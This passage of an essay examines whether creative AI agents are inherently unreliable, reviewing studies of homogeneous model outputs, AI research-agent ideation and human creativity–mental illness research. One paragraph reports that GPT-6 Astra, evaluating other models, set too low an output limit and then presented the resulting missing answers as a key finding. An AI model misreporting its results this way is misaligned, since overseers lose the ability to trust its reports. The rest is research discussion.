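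Jiang and colleagues report detailed results for 25 models. When one of these models answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

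In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed three of the original study's central results. The first was that metaphors about time form two clusters. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. In 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. These findings correct the two-cluster description but hardly show that the models are varied, since the river appears in 80–90% of the answers.

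Their second objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a subject and a form. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

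Neither group measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

The third disputed result was that developers must change how they train models, because a different sampling method had not helped. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this sampling method has no proven effect on variety, whereas changing the request does. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers' embeddings spread out much more. Among answers that a model could sort by idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise by more than chance could explain. A better instruction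 seems to make a model use its obvious idea less often, without clearly giving it more ideas. A more cautiously worded version of *Artificial Hivemind* treats training as one part of a broader remedy and describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

We can learn little about RLVR in particular from this dispute, because most of the requests have no answer that a program could check, and Jiang and colleagues did not identify the cause of the similarity. They mention shared training data and text written by other models as possible explanations.

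### Research ideas compared with human papers

The most direct evidence on invention comes from agents that propose research. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used such agents to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each attempt started from five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. They combined five language models with five ways of organising the work, including repeated self-criticism, discussion among several agents and tournaments between competing ideas. They asked for novelty in all the instructions, and in one for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Agents in all but the simplest set-up could also search for further papers.

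Tang and Yang compared the ideas with human papers in four ways. They used the starting papers to compare breadth, and later papers that cited at least one starting paper for the other three comparisons.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (average distance between ideas in the same area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
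| Citation score (estimated for AI ideas from similar human papers) | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The difference in breadth is only 7.5%, but it appeared with every model, every way of organising the work, and every scientific field except mathematics (11 of 12). Ideas from different models were hardly more varied than ideas from the same one, which supports the concern about combining models. About 90% of the agents' ideas included a method that did not appear in the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question.

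The comparison may exaggerate the agents' weakness. An idea built on five papers will tend to fall somewhere between them, whereas a human paper counted as later work if it cited even one of them. The human papers had also passed through months of research and selection before publication. The citation estimate is especially rough, since the same method only weakly predicts the citations of human papers (rank correlation of 0.155).

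Four of the five models were also fairly small. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, matched the human papers on estimated citations but had the narrowest range of ideas, with a breadth of 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the corresponding human papers. This resembles the trained model in the two-problem example, which produced better single ideas from a smaller range. But RLVR can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B, which dates from before this training became common, had a narrower range than the newer Qwen3 model.

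Tests of recent models on real research work suggest the same thing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new technique for training models. Epoch compared the agents' techniques with one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, even though the agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

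Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work in November 2026. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the previous round of tests, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones. It also describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models but set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Instead of trying a higher limit, Astra mistakenly reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

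## Whether creative people are less stable

People often expect an inventive machine to be unreliable because they already believe that inventive people are less stable. The belief is old. In *The mad-genius controversy* (2015), a set of slides from UC Davis, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton quotes Seneca's remark that no great genius ever existed without "some touch of madness", and an 1895 medical article that listed four possible results of bad heredity: early death, crime, insanity and, least often, genius. Humanistic psychologists such as Abraham Maslow believed the opposite, that creativity is a sign of superior mental health.

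The argument from creative people to machines assumes that people with a capacity for unusual ideas tend to be less stable, and that whatever connects the two traits in people would also connect them in a machine. Even a strong link in people would prove little about machines if it came from, say, the harsh criticism that artists face.

The first premise is really three claims, because "instability" can mean that creative people

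- suffer more mental illness,
- have a more volatile temperament, so that their moods and behaviour change more even when they are well, or
- make more mistakes.

Most of the research is about mental illness, which is less relevant to an agent's reliability than mistakes or volatility. Mistakes correspond to an agent's error rate, and volatility roughly corresponds to inconsistency between runs. But a depressive episode has no obvious counterpart in an agent, and a person who once had one may still work very carefully.

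### Interviews and biographies

The early studies looked at small groups of successful people. Andreasen (1987), in *Creativity and Mental Illness*, compared 30 writers who taught at the University of Iowa Writers' Workshop with 30 people of similar age, sex and education in other jobs, such as lawyers and hospital administrators. Twenty-four of the writers had had a mood disorder at some time in their lives, compared with nine of the others. Thirteen of the writers and three of the others had some form of bipolar disorder, in which depression alternates with periods of elation and high energy. Andreasen had set out to test for a link with schizophrenia, but nobody in either group had it.

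In 1989, the psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison studied 47 British writers and artists who had won major prizes. According to The Conversation's *Bipolar disorder and creativity are linked but not by some mad genius*, 38% had been treated for a mood disorder. Arnold Ludwig used books instead of interviews. He studied 1,005 eminent people whose biographies the *New York Times Book Review* had covered between 1960 and 1990. He found more depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia-like psychosis among those in the creative arts, according to *Creativity and mental disorder* (Kyaga, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2011).

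Another biographical survey, of 291 world-famous men, gave a more limited result. According to Post's (1996) summary, among men of the highest creative achievement, mental disorders and harmful personality traits were unusually frequent only in visual artists and writers. Writers had mood disorders about twice as often as the other high achievers.

The psychologist Judith Schlesinger criticises this research as unscientific in The Creativity Post's *The Psychopathology of Genius = Celebrity schadenfreude and gossip*. She objects to befriending a few hand-picked creative people, treating their very different skills as one psychological type and then acting as their "sole interviewer, guide, and judge". Skeptic's *The Persistent Myth of the Mad Genius* adds that Jamison had no comparison group and that such studies generalise from very special samples to everyone else.

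Much of this criticism is fair. Andreasen knew which of her subjects were writers, and she acknowledged that this could have biased her. Her definition of the milder form of bipolar disorder was also broad. Jamison had no comparison group, so her 38% can't show how much more common illness is among prize-winners than among similar people without prizes. Biographies also have a selection problem, since troubled people may be more likely to attract biographers.

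But one objection is wrong. Skeptic reports that Andreasen admitted her results were not statistically significant, when she wrote that only about the separate subtypes of mood disorder. For mood disorders as a whole, a difference as large as hers would arise by chance about once in a thousand such studies. Her writers do seem to have had more illness than her controls, though a study of 30 writers who taught at one workshop can't show how much more illness creative people in general have.

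### Records of a whole population

For a 2011 study, Simon Kyaga and his colleagues used the records of the entire Swedish population instead of a hand-picked sample. They identified 54,042 people whom hospitals had treated for schizophrenia between 1973 and 2003, 29,644 for bipolar disorder and 217,771 for unipolar depression, which has no periods of elation. They randomly drew ten controls of the same sex and birth year for each patient.

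They counted people as creative if they had reported an artistic or scientific occupation in at least one national census. Artistic occupations included authors, musicians, actors, photographers and designers. Scientific occupations included only university teachers.

The odds ratio for having a creative occupation was 1.35 for bipolar disorder, 0.98 for schizophrenia and 0.94 for depression. A ratio of 1 means that patients and controls were equally likely to have one. If 2.5% of controls have a creative occupation, a ratio of 1.35 means that about 3.3% of patients do. Jamison argued in *Great wits and madness* (2011), an editorial in the same issue, that the study added support for a link with bipolar illness in particular.

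A year later, *Mental illness, suicide and creativity* (Kyaga, Landén and colleagues, 2012) extended the study to almost 1.2 million patients, more diagnoses and some people treated outside hospital. The link looked much weaker, with the odds ratio for bipolar disorder falling to 1.08. The table also shows that the results were very different for scientists, artists and authors (who are included among the artists).

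| Diagnosis | All creative occupations | Scientific | Artistic | Authors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.21 | 2.21 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 2.09 |
| Unipolar depression | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.54 |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| Drug abuse | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.53 |
| Suicide | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

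Rates of every condition in the table, counting suicide as one, were higher among authors and lower among scientists. For creative professions as a whole, the paper found a clear increase only in bipolar disorder, and clearly lower rates of eight of the other ten conditions. The press release, Karolinska Institutet's *Link between creativity and mental illness confirmed* (2012), gave a different impression by opening with the statement that people in creative professions receive treatment for mental illness more often than the general population.

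Even for authors, the odds ratio for bipolar disorder is 2.21, lower than the 6.9 calculated from the figures in Andreasen's study. If 1% of other people have the disorder, about 2.2% of authors do.

The low ratios for scientists do not show that scientific work keeps people healthy, because a serious illness in early adulthood can prevent someone from finishing a doctorate. Accountants, whom Kyaga and colleagues included as a less creative comparison, also had normal or below-normal rates. The ratios for artists may be biased upward, because people who struggle to keep an ordinary job may turn to self-employment in the arts. The analysis left out nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia because they had no recorded occupation.

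MacCabe, Sariaslan and colleagues (2018), in *Artistic creativity and risk for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and unipolar depression*, dealt with part of this problem by looking at people's field of study, which usually came before their first hospital stay. Among 4.45 million Swedes, those with an artistic education had higher odds of later schizophrenia (odds ratio 1.90), bipolar disorder (1.62) and depression (1.39). The links persisted in comparisons between siblings, though they were somewhat weaker. To check for hidden bias, MacCabe and colleagues tested whether art students had more diabetes, and found they did not.

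So art students have a higher risk even of schizophrenia and depression, which the occupational records had partly hidden. The risk of schizophrenia is still low. Only 0.46% of the whole sample had a hospital diagnosis of it, so an odds ratio of 1.90 means that fewer than one art student in a hundred had one. When artistic subjects were defined more broadly, the link with schizophrenia was barely significant.

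All these studies measure creativity crudely. Oxford University Press (2015) published the objection that such definitions count people who copy photographs or enrol in writing courses as creative, though they are not creative in the way Henri Matisse was. Kyaga and colleagues reply that experts' opinions are a poor standard too, since many artists and scientists whom experts once admired are now obscure. The objection matters for the comparison with machines because the argument concerns the ability to produce unconventional ideas, and a job title is weak evidence of that ability.

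### Healthy relatives

The results for relatives are the most useful part of the Swedish research for this argument. In the 2012 study, parents of people with schizophrenia had an odds ratio of 1.51 for a creative occupation, and siblings had one of 1.26. For bipolar disorder, the ratios were 1.33 for parents, 1.20 for siblings and 1.11 for children. None of these relatives had the patient's diagnosis. Relatives of people with alcohol problems showed no such increase.

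Something that runs in these families therefore seems to favour creative work without making everyone who has it ill. The 2011 study found that the link faded in more distant relatives. Half-siblings with the same mother did not differ clearly from those with the same father, even though they more often grow up together, since most children stay with their mother after a divorce. Both findings suggest genes more than upbringing, but the half-sibling comparison included too few people to settle the matter.

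In *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder predict creativity* (2015), Power and colleagues tested directly whether creativity and these illnesses share genes. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a person's chance of developing an illness. The study used genetic data from more than 80,000 Icelanders, according to WGBH's *Do Creativity and Schizophrenia Share a Small Genetic Link* (2015). Members of artistic societies and people in creative professions had higher risk scores for both illnesses, and the researchers found the same pattern in about 35,000 other people from the Netherlands and Sweden.

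The link between creativity and mental disorders is almost certainly real but extremely weak. Hyperallergic's *Icelandic Scientists Find Link Between Creativity and Mental Disorders* reports that genetic variants linked to mental disorders explain about 0.25% of the variation in artistic ability. The geneticist David Cutler compared this to explaining 13 feet of a one-mile distance between himself and a real artist. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.05, so a person's genetic risk is almost useless for predicting whether that person is creative.

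Later genetic research is consistent with the difference between writers and scientists in the Swedish records. In *A comprehensive investigation into the genetic relationship between music engagement* (2023), people with a higher genetic risk of depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia reported more artistic achievement. For depression and schizophrenia, writing explained the link. A higher genetic risk of depression was associated with less scientific achievement, but a higher risk of bipolar disorder was associated with more.

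*Genome-wide association study of school grades identifies genetic overlap* (2023) looked at 167,575 American veterans. People in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media jobs scored higher on a genetic measure associated with both better language performance and a higher risk of several psychiatric disorders. Part of the link between writing and mental illness may therefore be specific to language. If so, the link is a poor reason to expect trouble from an agent that invents editing tools or training methods.

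Even for bipolar disorder, the link with creative work depends on the occupation. In *The role of bipolar disorder and family wealth in choosing creative occupations*, Biasi, Dahl and Moser (2024) used records for the population of Denmark and found that people with the disorder were more likely than others to be musicians, but this was not true of every occupation.

The evidence that creative people are more prone to mental illness is good for writers, moderate for other artists and weak for scientists. Scientists are the closest human counterpart to an agent that looks for better methods, so the claim has the least support in the group most relevant to self-improving AI.

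### The mad-genius paradox

Creative people could still be healthier than average overall while the greatest of them are at higher risk. Simonton calls this the mad-genius paradox, in a 2014 paper of that name. *The Mad-Genius Paradox* sets out two propositions that people tend to treat as contradictory:

- Among all people, those who create something that contributes to an established field have better mental health than those who never do.
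- Among creators, the most creative are at higher risk of mental illness than the less creative.

Both can be true because a few people produce a large share of the work in any field. Under Lotka's law, the number of people who produce *n* works is proportional to 1/*n*². Simonton (2014), in *Can creative productivity be both positively and negatively correlated with psychopathology*, gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose that the number of people with *n* works is 100/*n*², up to a maximum of ten works, and that the risk of illness is

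*R*(*n*) = −0.1 + 0.1*n*.

| Works produced | People | Risk of illness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 25 | 10% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% |

The risk rises steeply with output, but it averages only 9% across all creators because about 65% of them produced a single work and have no risk. Simonton supposes that people who create nothing have a risk of 46%. With these numbers, only creators with six or more works are at greater risk than non-creators, and they make up fewer than 6% of all creators. A researcher would therefore find a lot of illness by interviewing only famous people, but unusually good health by surveying ordinary professionals.

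This proves that the two propositions are compatible, but it is not evidence that either is true. The Swedish records fit the first fairly well, apart from the problem that illness can keep people out of a profession. They can't be used to test the second, because a census does not record how good anyone's work is. The higher rate of illness among authors than among scientists is a difference between fields, not between great and minor creators.

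Simonton's slides include a more direct test. For 204 historic creators, he combined Post's ratings of illness with eminence scores from 1 to 100 that Charles Murray had compiled from reference works. Across all 204, illness and eminence were practically unrelated (*r* = −0.07). Simonton then fitted a separate curve for each field. The table shows the eminence that each curve predicts at four levels of illness.

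| Field | People | None | Mild | Marked | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 42 | 40 | 54 | 50 | 28 |
| Composers | 50 | 13 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| Thinkers | 23 | −2 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Writers | 49 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Artists | 40 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 25 |

For writers and artists, predicted eminence keeps rising as mental illness becomes more severe, as the paradox requires. For scientists, it is highest with mild symptoms and lowest with severe ones. Simonton concludes that a link exists but differs so much between fields that the overall effect is zero.

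The curves are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. Illness explains only 3% of the differences in eminence among writers, 4% among artists and 11% among scientists. By a standard significance test on the figures in the slides, chance could plausibly have produced any one of the five curves. The fit is also rough, since the curve for thinkers predicts a negative value on a scale that starts at 1. So there is some evidence for the first half of the paradox, but very little for the second outside the studies of eminent writers that prompted it.

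The 2023 review *Navigating the multiple dimensions of the creativity-mental disorder link* reports that eminent scientists with mental health conditions often worked in ways that overturned a discipline, while healthy scientists more often became eminent once the new approach was established. If this holds up, mental illness might be associated with the most unconventional science even though it is less common among scientists in general. However, historians may also be quicker to notice odd behaviour in a scientist who overturned a discipline than in one who did excellent routine work.

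### Temperament

Personality tests also cover healthy people, so they bear more directly on the claim about volatility. In Scientific American's *The Science of Genius*, Simonton reports that very creative writers tend to score higher on the parts of a standard test related to mental illness. Extremely creative artists score higher on a scale called psychoticism, as do psychologists whose work has had a large impact. Despite its name, this scale measures traits such as being egocentric, cold, impulsive and aggressive. Psychiatric Times' *Are Genius and Madness Related* adds that artists score higher than scientists. It also notes that the classic studies of eminent people date from the 1950s and 1960s.

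A person can score high on psychoticism without being volatile, by being cold and egocentric in the same way every day. Impulsiveness is the only trait on the list that would make a person less predictable, and a total score doesn't show how much of the difference comes from it. Simonton also gives no effect sizes, so his review establishes the direction of the difference but not its size.

Eminent scientists, by contrast, tend to be withdrawn, solemn and preoccupied with their own thoughts, but also precise and critical. Such people may be difficult company, but their work is likely to be careful. The genetic study of musicians and other achievers is consistent with this, since people with a higher genetic tendency to neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood) reported less scientific achievement. Tolerance of ambiguity and openness to new experience do go with creative achievement,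 but these traits make people more willing to try new things and don't imply mood swings.

Mood changes can make output uneven. *The Manic Idea Creator* repeats an estimate that the composer Robert Schumann averaged 12.3 pieces in his manic episodes and 2.7 in his depressive ones. But most of the writers Andreasen studied said they wrote mainly in the normal periods between highs and lows. If they were right, instability did more to interrupt their creative work than to produce it.

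The evidence therefore suggests that highly creative artists tend to have a more unusual and sometimes more impulsive temperament, which is a weaker claim than the popular one. The evidence that they are more volatile is weak, and there is hardly any evidence that creative scientists are.

### Mistakes

None of these studies was designed to compare how often creative people and others make mistakes, which is the comparison that matters most for an agent's reliability. A few included tests with right and wrong answers, and creative people did at least as well as other people on them.

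Andreasen gave 15 of her writers and 15 controls a difficult test in which they had to complete 36 visual patterns. The writers averaged 25.3 correct answers and the controls 25.6. The writers did better than the controls on vocabulary and about as well on the other tests. Almost every Swedish man took the army's intelligence test at 18 or 19, so its scores can be used for a much larger comparison. On a scale from 1 to 9, men without any of the three diagnoses averaged 5.1, men who went into artistic occupations 5.9, and men who went into scientific ones 7.5.

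These results don't rule out that creative people make more mistakes in daily work. An intelligence test is short, and the person taking it knows that every question has one correct answer, so it can't show whether creative people check routine work less carefully or more often misjudge situations where the rules are unclear. Psychologists have also proposed reasons why creative people might make more mistakes, such as a weaker tendency to filter out irrelevant information. Still, a general tendency to get things wrong ought to lower test scores, and these results show no such effect.

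Biographers and psychologists do document many failed attempts by creative people. While planning *Guernica*, Pablo Picasso drew a human head on a bull's body, then gave up the idea and went back to an earlier bull's head. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz compared himself to a climber who doesn't know the way and often has to retrace his steps. Both men rejected their failed ideas before anyone else had to rely on them. These failures are evidence for the argument's second premise, that most unusual ideas are wrong. The third premise needs evidence that inventive people let more errors into their finished work, and research on creative people has not provided it.

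## Why creative thinking produces errors, and what carries over to machines

Psychologists have proposed several ways creative thinking could lead to errors. The best studied involves attention. People and other animals learn to ignore things that have never mattered, such as a noise that nothing follows. This tendency, called latent inhibition, saves effort but slows learning if the noise later begins to signal something. People with weak latent inhibition keep noticing such things, so more seemingly irrelevant information enters their thinking, where it could contribute to a new idea or to confusion.

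### A weak filter and what it lets in

Carson, Peterson and Higgins (2003), in *Decreased latent inhibition is associated with increased creative achievement in high-functioning individuals*, tested this idea on 182 Harvard students. According to a report from Harvard (2003), students first listened to nonsense syllables over background noise they were meant to ignore. They then had to work out which sound went with yellow lights, and the answer was the noise. Those with weak latent inhibition found the connection sooner.

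Students with many creative achievements had weaker latent inhibition than students with few. The effect size was *r* = 0.31, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation. The difference was larger among 25 "eminent" achievers, all under 21, who were seven times more likely to have low latent inhibition scores than high ones. According to Harvard Magazine's *Ideas Rain In*, a student could qualify as eminent through achievements such as selling a published novel or having an invention patented and built.

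*The relationship between latent inhibition, divergent thinking, and eyewitness memory* (Badiola-Lekue, Arriola and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of whether creative people are worse at filtering out information that has seemed irrelevant before. In the study, 116 students played a baseball video game in which the ball came too fast to hit by sight, but a dog barked just before each pitch. Half the students had already heard the bark ten times with nothing following it, and they learned to use it more slowly than the others. Within this half, those who learned best also thought of more, and more unusual, uses for everyday objects (*r* = 0.305). In this task, then, students with a weak filter found the right answer sooner. Any extra errors would have to come from situations where the information other people ignore really is irrelevant.

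The students also watched a video of a theft and described it. In the half that had heard the bark beforehand, better batters mentioned more minor details, such as the thief's cap (*r* = 0.32), and about as many central ones. The 116 descriptions contained only six false statements, too few to analyse. So the weak filter seems to have let in extra true information. Describing a short video is an easy test, though, and the first result may partly reflect general quickness. The correlation for minor details was 0.09 in the other half, and with 58 students in each half, chance could explain the difference.

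Researchers also disagree about whether creative people have a permanently weak filter. Badiola-Lekue and colleagues suggest that some people normally ignore irrelevant things but quickly return their attention to them when circumstances change. Zabelina, Saporta and Beeman (2015), in *Flexible or leaky attention in creative people*, propose that both types exist. They suggest that people with real creative achievements may have "leaky" attention, while people who do well on tests of producing many ideas have selective but flexible attention. A permanent leak could disturb all of a person's work, including routine work, which flexible attention would not necessarily do.

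### When the same filter does harm

Carson (2014), in *Leveraging the "mad genius" debate*, acknowledges that her studies did not test whether weak inhibition was a passing state or a lasting trait. Her shared-vulnerability model explains how it could help some people and harm others. In this model, creative people and people prone to mental illness share some partly inherited tendencies, including weak filtering, attraction to novelty, unusual connections between brain areas and changeable moods. The outcome depends on a person's other abilities. Someone with high intelligence can combine the extra material that weak filtering lets in into new ideas without being overwhelmed by it. *The Manic Idea Creator* lists good working memory (holding and manipulating several things in mind) and flexible thinking as further protection. Poor working memory and a tendency to get stuck on one response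 increase the risk.

If the model is right, an inventive mind makes errors when it takes in more than it can sort. There is better evidence that taking in more helps creativity than that it causes errors. In *Solitary Minds and Social Capital* (2011), Kéri studied 111 Hungarian adults using a different test of latent inhibition, based on finding odd shapes on a screen. Weak inhibition and high IQ each predicted creative achievement, about equally strongly. The number of relatives and friends a person was regularly in contact with predicted it better than either.

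But Kéri's analysis added the two effects together, so it did not test whether intelligence changes what a weak filter does. Kéri also excluded people with psychiatric disorders, and the Harvard groups had average IQs between 120 and 130, so neither study could show what happens to people with a weak filter and little protection.

### Stability and plasticity

The personality psychologist Colin DeYoung describes stability and plasticity as two separate traits, whereas the popular view of creative people treats steadiness and inventiveness as opposite ends of one scale. Stability combines emotional steadiness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and helps a person keep to existing goals despite impulses and distractions. Plasticity combines extraversion and openness to experience, and leads a person to explore and form new goals. The opposite of stability is instability, and the opposite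 of plasticity is rigidity, so a person can be steady and exploratory, or erratic and rigid. If the two traits were unrelated, one person in four would be above the median on both, but nobody would be if they were opposite ends of one scale.

*Creativity and schizophrenia spectrum disorders across the arts and sciences* reports that openness is consistently associated with creativity, and that students with weak latent inhibition scored higher on openness. This links the weak filter to plasticity, and a weak filter need not come with low stability. Kéri's data are consistent with this. Creative achievement correlated with unusual experiences (0.22), such as magical thinking, but hardly at all with disorganised thinking (−0.01) or with impulsive, antisocial traits (0.00).

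DeYoung's traits describe differences between people, so they can't show that an AI agent could explore more without becoming less stable. They do give reason to doubt that an inventive mind must be unstable.

### Ideas that nobody can vouch for in advance

A different explanation applies to creative thinkers of any temperament. In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as blind variation and selective retention. By "blind" he meant that people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, not that they produce them at random. They then drop the ideas that experience or testing gives evidence against and keep the rest.

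Simonton, whose work on eminent creators appeared earlier, developed this theory and proposed a measure of creativity. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, state it as

creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*),

where *p* is the probability that the idea would occur, *u* is its usefulness when tested, and *v* is how far people knew beforehand that it would work. All three range from 0 to 1.

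Suppose an agent often runs out of time on its tasks. It might store the results of slow calculations so that it doesn't have to repeat them. This is a standard remedy that the agent was likely to think of and that is well known to work. Or it might try a method from an unrelated field that seldom occurs to anyone and has little evidence that it works. The table gives invented values for these two ideas and for two variations on the second.

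| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard remedy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rare idea with little support, which works | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Rare idea with little support, which fails | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rare idea with strong support, which works | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The standard remedy scores zero even though it is very useful, because 1 − *v* is zero. By this definition, an idea can be creative only if there was some doubt about whether it would work, so a creative thinker must risk being wrong. The two rare ideas with little support look the same until somebody tests them.

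Under this definition, the risk lies only in the proposal. Once a test shows that an unusual method works, reusing it is dependable but no longer creative. Failed ideas also score zero, so a generator doesn't become more creative just by producing more errors.

The measure also separates the two meanings of "improbable" in the argument's second premise. An idea has a low *p* if it is unlikely to occur to anyone, and a low *v* if there is doubt about whether it will work. The fourth idea in the table is rare but well supported. It scores almost nothing, yet an agent would gain as much from adopting it as from the risky idea that happened to work. An agent's builder wants useful changes, whether or not they are creative in Simonton's sense, and can get some of them without much risk. The conflict is unavoidable only for ideas that existing knowledge can't support.

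### Whether an inventor has to believe

Somebody still has to spend time on ideas that will probably fail, and people may find this hard unless they believe in those ideas. The physicist Michael Nielsen and the writer Julia Galef debated this in 2017.

Nielsen argues in *Is there a tension between creativity and accuracy?* that mistaken conviction can protect a new idea. The physicist Richard Feynman, his first example, kept going by telling himself that his competitors were on the wrong track. Feynman eventually gave up his original idea, that electrons do not act on themselves, and adopted some of his competitors' ideas, but by then he had worked so hard that he had found something. Nielsen's more extreme example is Joseph Weber, a pioneer in the search for gravitational waves, who wrongly believed for decades that his detectors worked. But the leaders of LIGO, the project that later detected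 the waves, have said that Weber's work was a major stimulus for theirs.

Nielsen describes the useful kind of conviction as a "creative cocoon", a set of stories that people tell themselves to protect a half-formed idea from their own doubts. This gives them time, possibly years, to find out whether the idea has merit.

In *Does irrationality fuel innovation?*, Galef replies that overconfidence usually stifles experiments, because most people are too sure that strange ideas will fail. She thinks a person can pursue an unlikely idea for its expected value, which is the chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding. An idea with a 2% chance of repaying its cost a hundred times over is worth twice its cost on average. Someone can work on it while correctly believing that it will probably fail. Galef knows people who work this way on preventing global catastrophes.

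She also suggests temporarily suspending disbelief. The mathematician Spencer Greenberg works intensely on a project as if he were certain of it, but stops occasionally to judge whether it is worth continuing. Galef admits that these methods may suit only a few people. If most innovators had to choose between overconfidence and doing nothing, she would agree that irrationality is essential to innovation.

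Both sides rely on anecdotes, and Weber's case has a selection problem. People remember his error because LIGO succeeded, but they forget scientists who clung to a wrong idea for decades and inspired nobody. Feynman's case is closer to Galef's position than it first appears, because Nielsen notes that Feynman was good at finding errors in the details of his own work. Feynman's conviction affected how hard he worked on an idea more than whether he finally accepted it.

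Conviction can still distort judgment. Nielsen points out that a funder who asks AI experts which research to support will hear views shaped by the experts' own insular convictions.

Alexander (2019), in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, applies similar reasoning to the people who produce ideas. He imagines a box that generates scientific hypotheses, where half of them are false and the rest are as important as relativity. He says it would be the most valuable object in the world, and guesses that this would hold even if only 1% of the hypotheses were true. He argues that people should value original thinkers in the same way and judge them by their best ideas. Isaac Newton, for example, spent years looking for codes in the Bible. Alexander suggests that the sensitivity to patterns behind Newton's physics also made him see patterns that weren't there. Physicists could still use his theory of gravity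 and ignore the codes.

The box's value depends on how well people can test its output. Suppose that one hypothesis in a thousand is true, and that a test passes every true one but also 1% of the false ones. About ten false hypotheses then pass for each true one. With the original box, where half the hypotheses are true, only one false hypothesis passes for every hundred true ones.

Alexander recognises part of this problem. He advises people who can't tell when others are wrong to follow conventional sources, and accepts that someone's 99 stupid ideas should make us more suspicious of the hundredth. One commenter regretted having used Alexander's argument to persuade people to keep listening to a particular thinker. The commenter wrote that an unreliable source can mislead people for a long time, and that a community needs to know whose claims it can build on. Alexander replied that people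 filter ideas less well in conversation than when reading, and that he wished he had added more warnings. An agent could have the same problem if its checker reads persuasive arguments written by its generator.

### From one brain to many copies

Several of these difficulties arise because a person has to propose and judge ideas with the same brain. Doubt that would improve their judgment can weaken their motivation to continue. A reader of Nielsen's essay suggested that people are often more creative when they collaborate because one can daydream while the other checks. Another reader expected the tension to disappear when checking takes little effort, as is often the case in programming.

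A builder can take this separation much further. One copy of a model can propose changes, and another can evaluate them without access to the first copy's reasoning. The builder can also discard 99% of the proposals without discouraging anyone. A program can assign computing time to ideas by their expected value, as Galef recommends, without requiring the model to predict that they will succeed.

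Two human collaborators usually know different things, whereas two copies of a model have the same training. If a generator makes 100 bad proposals and an independent judge wrongly accepts 10% of them, ten get through. But if 30 of the 100 rest on a false belief that the judge shares, and it therefore accepts all 30 as well as 10% of the other 70, 37 get through. Giving the copies different instructions won't correct a false belief that both acquired in training.

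There is little direct evidence on how strongly a model's dispositions carry over from one role to another. The closest is a remark by Xu and colleagues that the literature an agent finds for itself lacks diversity in the same way its proposals do. An agent therefore can't rely on its own reading to broaden its ideas.

### Blind variation in AI research agents

Xu and colleagues applied Campbell's theory to AI research agents by limiting the information a model has about a problem while it generates ideas. This is almost the opposite of a weak filter, which gives a person more material. Both might work by reducing attention to whatever already seems relevant, but that is only an analogy.

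The agents worked in two stages. In the first, a model read a shortened description of a task, searched the scientific literature and proposed an idea with a supporting paper. In the second, the agent received the full description and turned the idea into a program, which an automatic evaluator scored. This confined the uncertainty to the first stage. The twelve tasks included planning spacecraft routes and predicting brain activity in zebrafish. Five models, among them Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each made 112 proposals per task at each level of detail in the task description.

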